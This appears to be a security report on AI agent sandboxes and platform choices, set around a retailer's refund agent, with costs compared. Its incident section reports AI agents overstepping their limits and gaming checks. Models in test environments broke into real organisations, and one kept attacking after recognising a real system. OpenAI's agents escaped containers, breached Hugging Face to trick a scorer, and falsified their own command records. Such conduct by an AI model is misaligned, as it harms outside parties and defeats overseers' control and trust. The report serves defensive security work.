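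When the refund agent refers a case that exceeds its limits to an employee, the request should show the customer's claim, the courier's record and any earlier refunds, because the agent's summary could repeat whatever misled it. If a dozen such cases come in overnight, one person can read them properly in the morning.

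## How have agent sandboxes failed in practice?

Companies rely on sandboxes to limit the damage from harmful actions that detectors and human reviewers miss. In most sandbox failures made public since 2025, the isolation between the agent's code and the host machine held, but data got out through an opening that someone had allowed or overlooked.

Three of these cases involve products that companies can buy. The others come from test environments in which AI developers measure how well their models can hack. The models in those tests ran without the usual safeguards and had instructions to attack something, which makes them far more dangerous than a refund agent. But the environments used much the same controls as a commercial sandbox, including isolated machines and network restrictions.

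### AgentCore's "complete isolation"

AWS originally advertised the Sandbox mode of AgentCore's Code Interpreter as offering "complete isolation with no external access". On 1 September 2025, researchers at the security company BeyondTrust told AWS that this wasn't true. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) explains that the mode blocked ordinary connections but still let code use DNS, the system that translates website names into numeric addresses. Although DNS requests are small, code can use them to send data out and receive commands.

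AWS reproduced the problem within three days. It released a fix on 1 November, but on 17 November it told the researchers it had withdrawn the fix because of "other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On 23 December it said it would not fix the problem and would instead change its description of the mode. A week later, AWS rated the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop.

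BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026. AWS responded that the service was working as expected, because Sandbox mode has to reach Amazon's S3 storage and needs DNS to do so. AWS now promises only "limited external network access" in its documentation. For complete isolation, AWS recommended VPC mode, which uses the customer's private network. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo gave Infosecurity Magazine the same advice for any interpreter that handles critical data. Customers can filter DNS requests in VPC mode, but they have to set up the connections and firewall rules themselves.

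AWS closed the DNS channel on 15 April, a month after BeyondTrust disclosed it publicly. BeyondTrust says data can no longer leave this way. Sandbox mode could still reach S3 as of May, so it evidently hadn't needed unrestricted DNS for that.

Customers who trusted the original description were therefore exposed for most of the seven and a half months between the report and the remedy. Checking the sandbox wouldn't have helped them much, since it still showed network access as off while data was leaving. BeyondTrust used its own test data and doesn't report any real thefts. Its demonstration began with a malicious spreadsheet, the kind of attachment the refund agent might open. The interpreter's permissions determined how much an attacker could steal, and the overly broad default roles described earlier would have made the theft much worse. The attack did not breach the microVM itself, and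 BeyondTrust praised AWS for using one.

### Two flaws in Anthropic's own code

Claude Cowork's proxy let an attacker steal a user's files through Anthropic's API, which was an approved destination. The attacker put his own access key in a malicious document, and the proxy didn't check whose key an upload used. An outside party reported the flaw to Anthropic.

Only the folder the user had shared with Cowork was at risk, because the virtual machine still kept Claude away from the computer's other files. Anthropic's new proxy checks the key and also blocks a type of request that could make Anthropic's servers fetch outside material for the sender.

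Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let a project run code before the user had answered. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings as it started, and those settings could contain a command. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could trigger that command without agreeing to anything. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing a project's settings.

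Anthropic's engineers conclude that the software a company builds itself is often the weakest part of its defences. The hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp were dependable, while the proxy they wrote for Cowork failed. Their conclusion is plausible, because attackers have been testing the widely used components for years. But it is based on one company's products, and OpenAI's worst failure began in an established product from another company.

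### Irregular's test environments

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model must break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a security-testing company, ran some of these tests for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total:

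- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company's web address matched the name of a fictional target. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model recognised that the system was real but continued its attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to human error.
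- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

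The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't start looking for them until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own breach. Anthropic stopped all cyber tests that day and had found the three incidents by the next day. The two victims it had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections before the tests and watching the logs live could have exposed the problem sooner. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on its contractors. It also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were off limits. That may be right, but Opus 4.7 kept going even after recognising a real system. The environment therefore had to enforce the limits, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

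Anthropic later searched far more widely, and the count rose to four, all in environments built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's follow-up leaves out another incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and employees for an eight-week investigation.

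Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Both developers blamed a misconfiguration. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, an Irregular spokesperson told BBC News that Meta's case involved the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, so the problem may have affected more than these three developers.

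ComplexDiscovery confirms that Irregular operated the environments in all three developers' cases. OpenAI's case, which it reported on 4 August, is separate from its attack on Hugging Face.

Irregular emphasised that the incidents weren't a "sandbox escape". This is accurate, because the models used a connection that was already open, but they still broke into other organisations.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

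In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test in an environment that OpenAI ran itself. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own container, without internet access.

The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internally hosted copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which could reach the internet to download packages. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it send other requests for them. The agents also used Artifactory as a message board, where they shared passwords and ways around the restrictions.

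There were warnings long before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory after gaining administrator access | Security staff took it offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
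| 7–8 July | Found another way to the internet | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert started the investigation that linked the agents to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI admits that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They treated the outage as a conventional security incident, closed the route they had found and let the tests resume.

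The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model that sorts its security alerts helped flag the intrusion. Hugging Face didn't yet know who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible.

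Hugging Face's investigators also had trouble analysing the attack with commercial AI models, because the providers' safety filters blocked the large amounts of real attack code they needed to submit. They switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own machines, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. A company that plans to investigate agent incidents with a hosted model should check beforehand that the provider will accept attack code.

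OpenAI also let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. By OpenAI's count, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could trick it.

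To hide their cheating, some agents tampered with their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements can be true if the logs correctly recorded the agent's request but the sandbox then ran something else. This is a good reason to compare the harness's log with a kernel record, as Sysdig's product does.

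Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7–13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mention. They didn't assess OpenAI's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

Unlike the other cases, this one included failures of the isolation itself. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their containers. Ten days later, other agents escaped from an Artifactory container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from this environment and now requires high-risk code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control. It also expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within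 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also monitors the written reasoning of its models more widely. It claims its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used hindsight from this incident to get better at detecting such behaviour, so the system might do worse against a different attack.

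The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, the sandbox service, had hosted there without requiring a login. They gained full control inside the customer's container and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says its platform and isolation weren't compromised. Even if that is true, the sandbox didn't protect an application that the customer had left open.

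### Causes and operators

The table sorts the cases by their main cause and by who operated the environment:

| Case | Operator | Main cause | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore's Sandbox mode | Vendor (AWS) | False promise: the isolation didn't cover DNS | Outside researchers |
| Claude Cowork | User, with the vendor's software | Permitted channel that a custom proxy didn't check closely enough | An outside party |
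| Claude Code | User, with the vendor's software | Flaw in a custom part: settings ran before consent | People who reported it to Anthropic |
| Tests of Anthropic's, Meta's and OpenAI's models | Contractor (Irregular) | Wrong configuration: internet access left on | Anthropic, for its own models, in a later review |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The company itself (OpenAI) | Permitted channel with unknown flaws in another company's software | Hugging Face |

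The causes overlap. The AgentCore failure involved both a permitted channel, DNS, and a false promise in AWS's description. In three of the five rows, the data left through a channel the system needed for ordinary work: DNS to find S3, Anthropic's API to run Cowork, and Artifactory to install software. An operator can't simply remove such a channel, so it has to restrict what can pass through.

The table doesn't show which type of operator is safest, because nobody has published how many sandboxes each type runs. Vendors, a contractor and a company running its own environment have all had failures. Several incidents can also come from one mistake. Irregular says Meta's case had the same cause as Anthropic's, so one faulty setup may account for most of the breaches in Irregular's tests.

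These are also only the failures that somebody discovered and chose to publish. BeyondTrust is a security company and benefits from publicising a flaw, while a vendor that finds one in its own product may fix it quietly. Attacks that monitoring stopped in time are rarely reported, so the last column doesn't show that operators' own monitoring is useless. None of these cases involved a hypervisor escape, but this is weak evidence that hypervisors are secure, since the attackers usually had an easier way out.

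The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in the summer that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. More have followed, but they came from a handful of companies. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents in which agents violated their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, which would better show how common they are.

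Anthropic's review comes closest to giving a failure rate. It found six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had a working internet connection. If only 600 did, for example, Claude would have broken into a real system in one of every 100 connected runs.

Such a rate wouldn't apply to business agents anyway. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents were less than 1% as likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with Codex's instructions and harness. The product flaws are more relevant to the retailer, because exploiting them didn't require a model with unusual hacking skills. A malicious spreadsheet was enough to get data out of AgentCore, and the retailer's refund agent opens spreadsheets from strangers every night.

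## How do managed platforms compare with controls a company builds itself?

A retailer that read about AgentCore's DNS leak might run the sandbox itself. It could also run everything else except the language model, or it could leave the agent's loop with a vendor and run only the part that executes code. The choice affects who has to fix a flaw and whose machines are exposed to a malicious spreadsheet, but it has much less effect on whether the agent issues bad refunds.

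### Three versions of the refund agent

In the hosted version, the retailer uses Claude Managed Agents with Anthropic's cloud sandbox. The retailer writes the instructions, sets the network rules and connects its own tools for order lookups, refunds and e-mail, and Anthropic runs the rest. The retailer's security team can open any step of a session in Anthropic's console and read the raw data, but it can't install a sensor on the machines that run the sandbox.

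Anthropic stores each session's history until the customer deletes it. As of 24 November 2026, it therefore excludes the service from zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep a customer's prompts and replies. It also excludes the service from its contracts for US patient records.

In the self-built version, the retailer runs the harness on its own server. It can write the loop from scratch or start from a library such as Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, which contains the harness of Claude Code. It starts a gVisor container for each e-mail and deletes it afterwards. It puts a gateway in front of the tools and sends all logs to its SIEM. It still rents the model, so every complaint and order record the agent looks up goes to the model's provider. But a company with a zero-retention agreement can apply it to these requests, which makes this version more private than the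 hosted one even if the same text goes to Anthropic in both.

In the mixed version, Anthropic runs the loop and the retailer runs the sandbox in its own network.

| | Hosted | Self-built | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs and patches the harness | Anthropic | The retailer | Anthropic |
| Who runs and patches the sandbox | Anthropic | The retailer | The retailer, or a sandbox service it hires |
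| Who runs and patches the gateway | Anthropic runs the credential proxy; the retailer can add a gateway in front of its tools | The retailer | Anthropic runs the credential proxy; the retailer runs the entry point to its network |
| Who keeps the logs | Anthropic, with export to the retailer | The retailer | Anthropic keeps the session log; the retailer keeps sandbox and network logs |
| Where an order record travels | To Anthropic, which stores it in the session history | To the model's provider | To Anthropic, which stores it in the session history |
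| Where an attached spreadsheet travels | The whole file goes to Anthropic's sandbox | The file stays with the retailer; text the agent reads goes to the model's provider | The file stays with the retailer; text the agent reads goes to Anthropic |
| What the security team can inspect | Model calls, tool calls and results | Everything except the model | Model calls, tool calls and results, plus processes and connections in the sandbox |
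| What the security team can change | Tools, permissions and network rules | Everything except the model | Tools and permissions, plus the sandbox's software and firewall |

In all three versions, the retailer owns the payment tool, including its €200 limit and daily total, and a customer who lies about a parcel gets €40.

### Open-source parts for builders

Companies that build their own controls rarely need to write the isolation themselves:

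| Part | What it does | Release stage | Work left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Puts a second kernel between a container and the host | Mature; Anthropic uses it for claude.ai | Start and delete containers, limit files and network, check that its own software runs |
| bubblewrap | Restricts what a program on Linux can reach | Mature; Anthropic uses it for Claude Code | Write rules for each folder, keep the shared kernel patched |
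| agentgateway | Passes tool calls to MCP servers and can check them on the way | Newer; confirm the stage of the current release | Write the rules, send all tool calls through it, block other routes |
| Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit | Checks tool calls against written policies | Newer; confirm the stage of the current release | Write the policies, connect the toolkit to the harness, test that it refuses forbidden calls |
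| NVIDIA OpenShell | Gives each agent a sandbox with rules in a text file | In preview in March 2026; open source under the Apache licence | Write the rules, protect the proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic |

The retailer would need at least one gateway to check details such as refund amounts and at least one sandbox, such as gVisor, to contain scripts, because neither can do the other's job. Anthropic has published the sandbox software it built around bubblewrap for Claude Code, so a company building its own controls doesn't have to write the sandbox rules from scratch.

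The work of connecting the parts is harder to avoid. Something has to start a sandbox when an e-mail arrives, give it the right files, and delete it even if the harness has crashed. Oxide (2026), which sells cloud hardware for companies' own data centres, published examples in October because customers kept asking how to do this with virtual machines. Unlike a container, a virtual machine keeps running after its main program exits. If the retailer's clean-up fails, last night's spreadsheet and any code inside it stay on a running machine. Oxide calls these questions "surprisingly difficult", but its press release also promotes its own product as a good place to answer them.

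A large engineering team can build these controls once and use them for many agents. iFood, a Brazilian food-delivery company, has more than 15,000 code repositories, and its teams used to build separate agent systems that each had to solve the problem of where to run the agent. According to OpenAI's *How iFood scales coding agents across 15,000 repositories*, iFood built one internal platform that has now completed over 25,000 runs. Fixed code copies the repository, sets up the working branch and later publishes the proposed change. The agent controls only the work between setup and publishing, which it does inside an isolated sandbox.

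OpenAI's customer story reports how many vulnerabilities iFood fixed but not whether anyone attacked the platform. The agent can also reach iFood's code host, its AWS services and Nexus, a package server. OpenAI's own agents escaped through a package server, so the Nexus connection deserves at least as much attention as the sandbox.

More complete open-source platforms are in development. IT-Administrator's *OpenClaw Enterprise* describes a free platform for running long-lived agents. The platform began at OpenAI and now belongs to the OpenClaw Foundation. Companies can replace its harness, model and sandbox separately. It had not reached version 1.0, and the foundation considered it suitable for internal pilots. It builds on OpenClaw, one of the four agents whose file rules ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes untrusted text. The foundation promises to strictly separate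 trusted and untrusted work, which a pilot should test.

NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) describes it as open software plus a reference design, with barriers outside the software the model runs in. A company still has to build the system from that design and operate it.

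### A loop at Anthropic and a sandbox at the retailer

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced self-hosted sandboxes as a public beta and MCP tunnels as a research preview. Neither had left that stage by late November. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* explains how the sandboxes work. For the refund agent, the steps would be:

1. The retailer's software creates a session for an e-mail, and Anthropic adds it to a queue.
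2. A worker, which is a program on the retailer's machine, claims the session. It contacts Anthropic over an outgoing web connection, so the retailer doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming traffic.
3. Claude runs at Anthropic and requests a tool call, such as a script that adds up a column in the attached spreadsheet.
4. The worker runs the script and sends the result back.
5. Anthropic stores the result in the session history and passes it to the model, which requests another call or finishes.

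If no worker is running, the session waits in the queue and the customer gets a late answer.

The term "self-hosted sandbox" is a little misleading, because the worker doesn't isolate anything by itself. In Anthropic's quickstart, the worker runs the agent's commands directly on the host, and the final test checks that the output describes the host's own kernel. If the retailer left this setup running on an office server, a malicious spreadsheet could exploit everything the worker can access there. To prevent this, the retailer has to put the worker in a container or virtual machine, or rent a sandbox. In Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents*, for example, Cloudflare supplies the sandboxes and egress control while Anthropic still runs the agent loop.

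The agent also needs the order database, which is inside the retailer's network. Anthropic can reach that network through an MCP tunnel. The retailer installs two programs, a connector from Cloudflare and a proxy from Anthropic. The connector opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare's network and keeps it open. When the model requests a lookup, Anthropic sends the request back through that connection, and the proxy passes it to the right MCP server.

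Anthropic's *Architecture and components* explains that requests travel from Anthropic to the customer, although the company describes the connection as outbound-only. A firewall log would show only an outgoing connection while a system outside the company queried the order database, so the security team should treat the tunnel as an entrance to the network.

According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, as of 25 November, Cloudflare can't read the requests because only the customer holds the key that decrypts them, but it does receive the connector's network address and the timing and volume of the traffic. The tunnel doesn't log in to the MCP server, so the retailer has to configure a login on each server. Tunnels are poorly suited to a service that has to work every night, because Anthropic makes no uptime promise for them and may withdraw them at any time.

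The retailer could avoid the tunnel by having the worker provide the order lookup as a tool. But if that tool runs in the same environment as the agent's scripts, the database login may be kept alongside model-written code. Anthropic abandoned that layout in its own service. The lookup should run as a separate program that the scripts can't read or change.

### Which risks move and which remain

A hosted sandbox keeps hostile code away from the retailer's network. If code in a spreadsheet escapes from Anthropic's container, it threatens Anthropic and perhaps other customers, whereas code that escapes from a sandbox on the retailer's office network could reach the retailer's own servers. Self-hosting can therefore make an escape more damaging for the customer, unless the sandbox is on a separate part of the network with no route to other systems.

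The retailer also becomes responsible for network errors. Under Anthropic's *Security model*, the customer's network and firewall rules determine what the sandbox can reach. Anthropic doesn't inspect the sandbox's software and couldn't detect tampering with it.

The worker holds a key that lets it collect sessions and return results. A thief with this key could presumably read waiting complaints and send the model false results, for example that a courier had lost a parcel. Anthropic can't know that the key has leaked, so the customer has to notice the leak, revoke the key and replace it. Anthropic recommends separate environments for groups of users who shouldn't trust each other, because each key works for only one environment.

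Local copies of the agent's memory can also cause problems. The worker copies the agent's stored memory into the sandbox and deletes the copy when the session ends, but if the worker crashes first, the copy stays. Even if the customer marks the memory as read-only, the agent's shell commands can change the local copy, and later steps in the same session will read the altered version. These changes don't affect the original at Anthropic.

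The risks that come from the text itself remain. Tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, according to its documentation, although the company advertised in May that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter. If the agent prints a spreadsheet to read it, Anthropic receives the contents and keeps them in the session history. Planted instructions still reach the model. The web search and page-fetching tools also still run on Anthropic's servers, outside the retailer's firewall.

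### OpenAI's two arrangements

OpenAI offers the Agents SDK, a library for customers who run the agent loop themselves, and a service that runs the loop for them. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a ready-made harness and built-in sandbox support for the SDK in *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026). Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agents SDK Harness and Portable Sandbox Manifests* that most earlier deployments ran the agent and its code in one environment, where credentials could leak. In *Agents SDK TypeScript Goes Sandbox-Native*, Vaughan (2026) writes that after the update, the harness runs on a server the customer trusts and the code runs in a separate sandbox, either on the customer's own machines or at a provider such as E2B or Modal.

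OpenAI's SDK separates the harness from the sandbox, but the customer is responsible for both. VentureBeat reported in May that OpenAI's approach lacks Anthropic's split between the agent loop and tool execution, which is true only in the sense that OpenAI didn't host the loop. A retailer using the SDK would be close to building its own controls, except that it wouldn't have to write the harness.

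OpenAI has since added a direct counterpart to Anthropic's arrangement. In the Agents API, which opened in public beta on 10 September, OpenAI hosts the Codex harness and the customer chooses where code runs (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). For a self-hosted sandbox, the customer installs a program called an executor, which runs shell commands, reads and writes files, and uses local MCP servers when the harness sends a request (OpenAI, *Self-hosted sandboxes*).

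The Codex harness is open source, so a security team can review how it handles tool calls, but a customer who finds a flaw can't patch the copy that OpenAI runs. Buyers who let OpenAI host the sandbox should also check the network setting, because the Agents API's hosted sandbox allows outbound traffic by default. OpenAI's older hosted shell containers block it by default.

### Running the vendor's whole platform

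In Anthropic's private beta from November, the customer runs the complete service on its own server. Anthropic presents this as an option for teams that previously had to build a platform because they wanted more than the sandbox in their own environment.

*Self-hosted Managed Agents* (Vonk, 2026) compares the announcement with the documentation and identifies several details that matter in a security review. Vonk didn't test the software.

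- If the customer sends model requests directly to Anthropic, each one carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment. They contain no names or content, and the customer can't switch them off. The server doesn't send them to other providers.
- If a safety filter declines a request to Anthropic, another Claude model may answer instead, possibly a less capable one. The customer sees the switch only in the session's history, but can disable it.
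- The server never deletes a session because of its age. If the retailer forgets to set up deletion, customers' complaints and addresses pile up in its own database.

The second point matters for the refund agent, because a company that tested its agent with one model may find another model deciding refunds.

According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's proxy protects credentials only in MCP tool calls and supported API requests, where it adds them itself. A company should therefore check how the agent logs in to any other service.

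In the Amazon Bedrock preview, AWS runs the harness and stores the session history. Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* reports that AWS doesn't share the data with Anthropic and that AWS's operators can't read it. This setup suits a company that already trusts AWS with its data and doesn't want to run a server.

Since early December 2026, Claude can also run inside a customer's data centre. According to Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026), the customer supplies space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates the machines. This keeps prompts on the premises, which no earlier arrangement could do with Claude. Akbank in Turkey and Petrobras in Brazil are considering this setup, but it makes little sense for a single refund agent.

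### Patches, expertise and custom code

When a vendor fixes a flaw in a hosted service, every customer gets the fix. A company that builds its own proxy has to write and test the fix itself, and it may never learn of the flaw. Outsiders reported the flaws in Cowork, Claude Code and AgentCore, but few researchers will study a proxy that only one company uses. Its obscurity does offer some protection, because attackers gain less from a flaw that exposes one company than from one that may expose thousands.

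Even experts find patching hard. OpenAI's agents escaped from one container through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public. A retailer with two administrators should assume that it will also leave known flaws open.

The drawback of buying a platform is that customers can't fix the vendor's part of it. AgentCore customers could switch to another network mode, but they had to wait for AWS to close the DNS channel in their current one. A company running its own sandbox could have blocked DNS the day it heard about the problem, provided it had someone to follow such reports and change the rule.

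Anthropic makes a different argument for buying, that harnesses need constant work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its task as it approached the limit on how much text it could process at once, so Anthropic's engineers made the harness clear that text periodically. With Opus 4.5 the problem disappeared and the fix only added overhead. This is a good reason not to write a harness for agents that work for hours. A refund takes a handful of tool calls and shouldn't come near the limit, so the retailer would gain little from having a vendor do this upkeep. A vendor's changes to a hosted harness can also alter an agent's behaviour, so the retailer should rerun its refund tests regularly.

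A company that builds its own controls can see more of what its agents do. It can monitor the sandbox's processes and compare them with the harness's log, which customers of a hosted platform normally can't do. But the extra data helps only if somebody acts on it. In June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, and staff let the test continue.

Anthropic's engineers found that standard isolation parts held while the code they wrote themselves failed. This counts against building, because a company that builds its own controls has to write the same kind of surrounding parts. For the self-built refund agent, these include the code that starts and deletes sandboxes, the egress rules, the credential handling, and the log from which a crashed session resumes.

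The same warning applies to vendors. Anthropic's own proxy failed, and every Cowork user received it along with the reliable hypervisor. AgentCore's microVM also held, but the network mode AWS had built around it leaked. By buying a platform, the retailer replaces its own custom code with the vendor's, which more people use and test but the retailer usually can't read. A buyer should ask which parts are standard, which the vendor wrote itself, and who outside the vendor has tested them.

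A mixed arrangement requires less custom code but divides responsibility for the controls between two companies, or three if the sandbox is rented. Models broke into real systems from Irregular's test environments partly because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access. A retailer could make the same mistake if it assumed that Anthropic's allowlist covered its self-hosted sandbox. One named person at the retailer should be responsible for checking from inside the sandbox that forbidden connections fail.

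### Matching the arrangement to the work

A company choosing between a managed platform and its own controls should usually consider its staff's skills first, because a company that can't patch a sandbox and respond to its alerts shouldn't run one. The number of agents then determines whether it is worth building the surrounding software. Data sensitivity alone is a poor basis for the choice, since a badly run private sandbox can expose more than a well-run hosted one. The table applies these criteria to typical cases, with release stages as of early December 2026.

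| Workload | Data sensitivity | Staff skill | Number of agents | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant that reads public web pages | Low | No security specialists | A few | Hosted, with no access to internal systems |
| The retailer's refund agent | Medium: names, addresses, purchases | A few developers | One | Hosted, with a closed network and limits in the retailer's own payment tool |
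| Coding agents that work on private source code | High | A team that already runs containers and firewalls | Dozens | Mixed, with the sandbox in a separate part of the network |
| Agents for a company that keeps its data in AWS | High | AWS administrators, but no team for an agent platform | A few to dozens | AWS-hosted harness with code in the company's account; pilots only while it is in preview |
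| Agents that read US patient records | Very high | Experienced security and operations staff | Any | Self-built, with a model service that the company's health-data contract covers |
| Routine changes across thousands of repositories | High | A dedicated platform team | Hundreds or more | Self-built on standard isolation parts, or the vendor's self-hosted platform once it leaves beta |

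## What does each option cost?

Platform fees for a single agent are small. Hosting the retailer's refund agent would cost about $100 a year, less than the language model it uses or the time employees spend on refunds that a control wrongly blocks. Most of the cost of building a platform in-house is staff, so it pays off only at a scale few companies reach. All prices below are US list prices before tax and discounts.

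### What hosted platforms charge for

Claude Managed Agents charged $0.08 per hour of active session time as of 15 October 2026, according to *Claude Managed Agents Pricing* (Kaur, 2026), a guide from the competing vendor TrueFoundry. Idle time is free, and model usage costs extra. *Claude Managed Agents Pricing and Beta Limits* (Dora) lists the same rate and a charge of $10 per 1,000 web searches.

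AWS and Google Cloud charge for memory and for processor time, which they measure in vCPU-hours (a vCPU is a virtual processor). AWS bills for what an agent uses, so there is no processor charge for its microVMs while the agent waits for the model (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*). Google Cloud bills for what the customer allocates to the agent, although it doesn't charge for its runtime between a user's prompts (*Agent Platform pricing*).

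| Service | Charging unit | List price | As of | What raises the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Active session-hour | $0.08 | 15 October 2026 | Slow tools and long tasks |
| AgentCore Runtime v1 and Code Interpreter | vCPU-hour and GB-hour used | $0.0895 and $0.00945 | 16 November 2026 | Heavy computation, large files in memory |
| AgentCore Runtime v2 | vCPU-hour and GB-hour used | $0.1276 and $0.0169 | 16 November 2026 | The same |
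| AgentCore instances | Machine-hour | The machine's normal price plus 12% | 16 November 2026 | Machines left running |
| Google's runtime and sandboxes | vCPU-hour and GiB-hour allocated | $0.085 and $0.009, after a small free allowance | 5 September 2026 | Oversized allocations, waiting for the model |

A company that rents only a sandbox from Daytona, Modal or Vercel can compare the quoted price with the Code Interpreter rate if both providers measure processor time the same way.

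The billing unit can matter more than the rate. AWS gives the example of a support agent that handles a million requests a month, in ten-minute sessions that each use the processor for only one minute. AWS calculates a bill of $6,703 under version 2 of its runtime. The same usage would cost $4,051 at version 1 rates. The version 2 bill already includes the saving from reclaiming memory that has been idle for two minutes, so version 1 might charge for more memory. But even if version 1 charged for the peak of 2.5 GB throughout, the bill would be $5,429.

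The same month would cost up to $13,333 on Claude Managed Agents, and about $17,900 on Google's platform with one vCPU and 2.5 GiB allocated throughout. Google's bill is the highest, although its processor rate is the lowest in the table. Both figures assume that the agent never waits for a person, and would be lower if it did. The services also differ in scope, since Anthropic's fee includes the harness.

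Checking tool calls against fixed rules adds little to the cost. In AWS's example, an agent makes ten million tool calls a month. AWS would charge $50 to pass them all through its gateway and $250 to check them all against a policy. Google's gateway would cost about $57 for the same number of calls, at $0.085 per 15,000.

Some components have no final price yet. AWS doesn't charge for stored session files or for Insights, its tool for analysing failures, while they are in preview. Google started charging for its gateway in July 2026 and planned to charge for Semantic Governance, its check on an agent's purpose, later in the year. A company that tests a free preview should budget for the eventual price.

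### Model usage costs more than hosting

Model providers charge by the token, which here means a fragment of a word, not an access token. Anthropic's normal input price for Claude Opus 5.5 is $4 per million tokens. For text the model has recently processed and stored, it charges 5% of that, or $0.20 per million.

Suppose the refund agent handles 100 e-mails a night, works for two minutes on each, and calls the model five times with about 10,000 tokens of text. Each e-mail costs $0.20 in input tokens and less than a third of a cent in session time. Over a year, that comes to $7,300 for input and $97 for session time, plus the cost of the model's output. If nearly all the text stays the same between calls, storing it cuts the input cost to about $2,100.

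The harness resends the text at every step, so its design affects the bill more than the hosting rate does. A harness that used 10% more tokens without caching would add $730 a year, over seven times the hosting fee. A company choosing between platforms should run the same tasks on each and compare the total bills.

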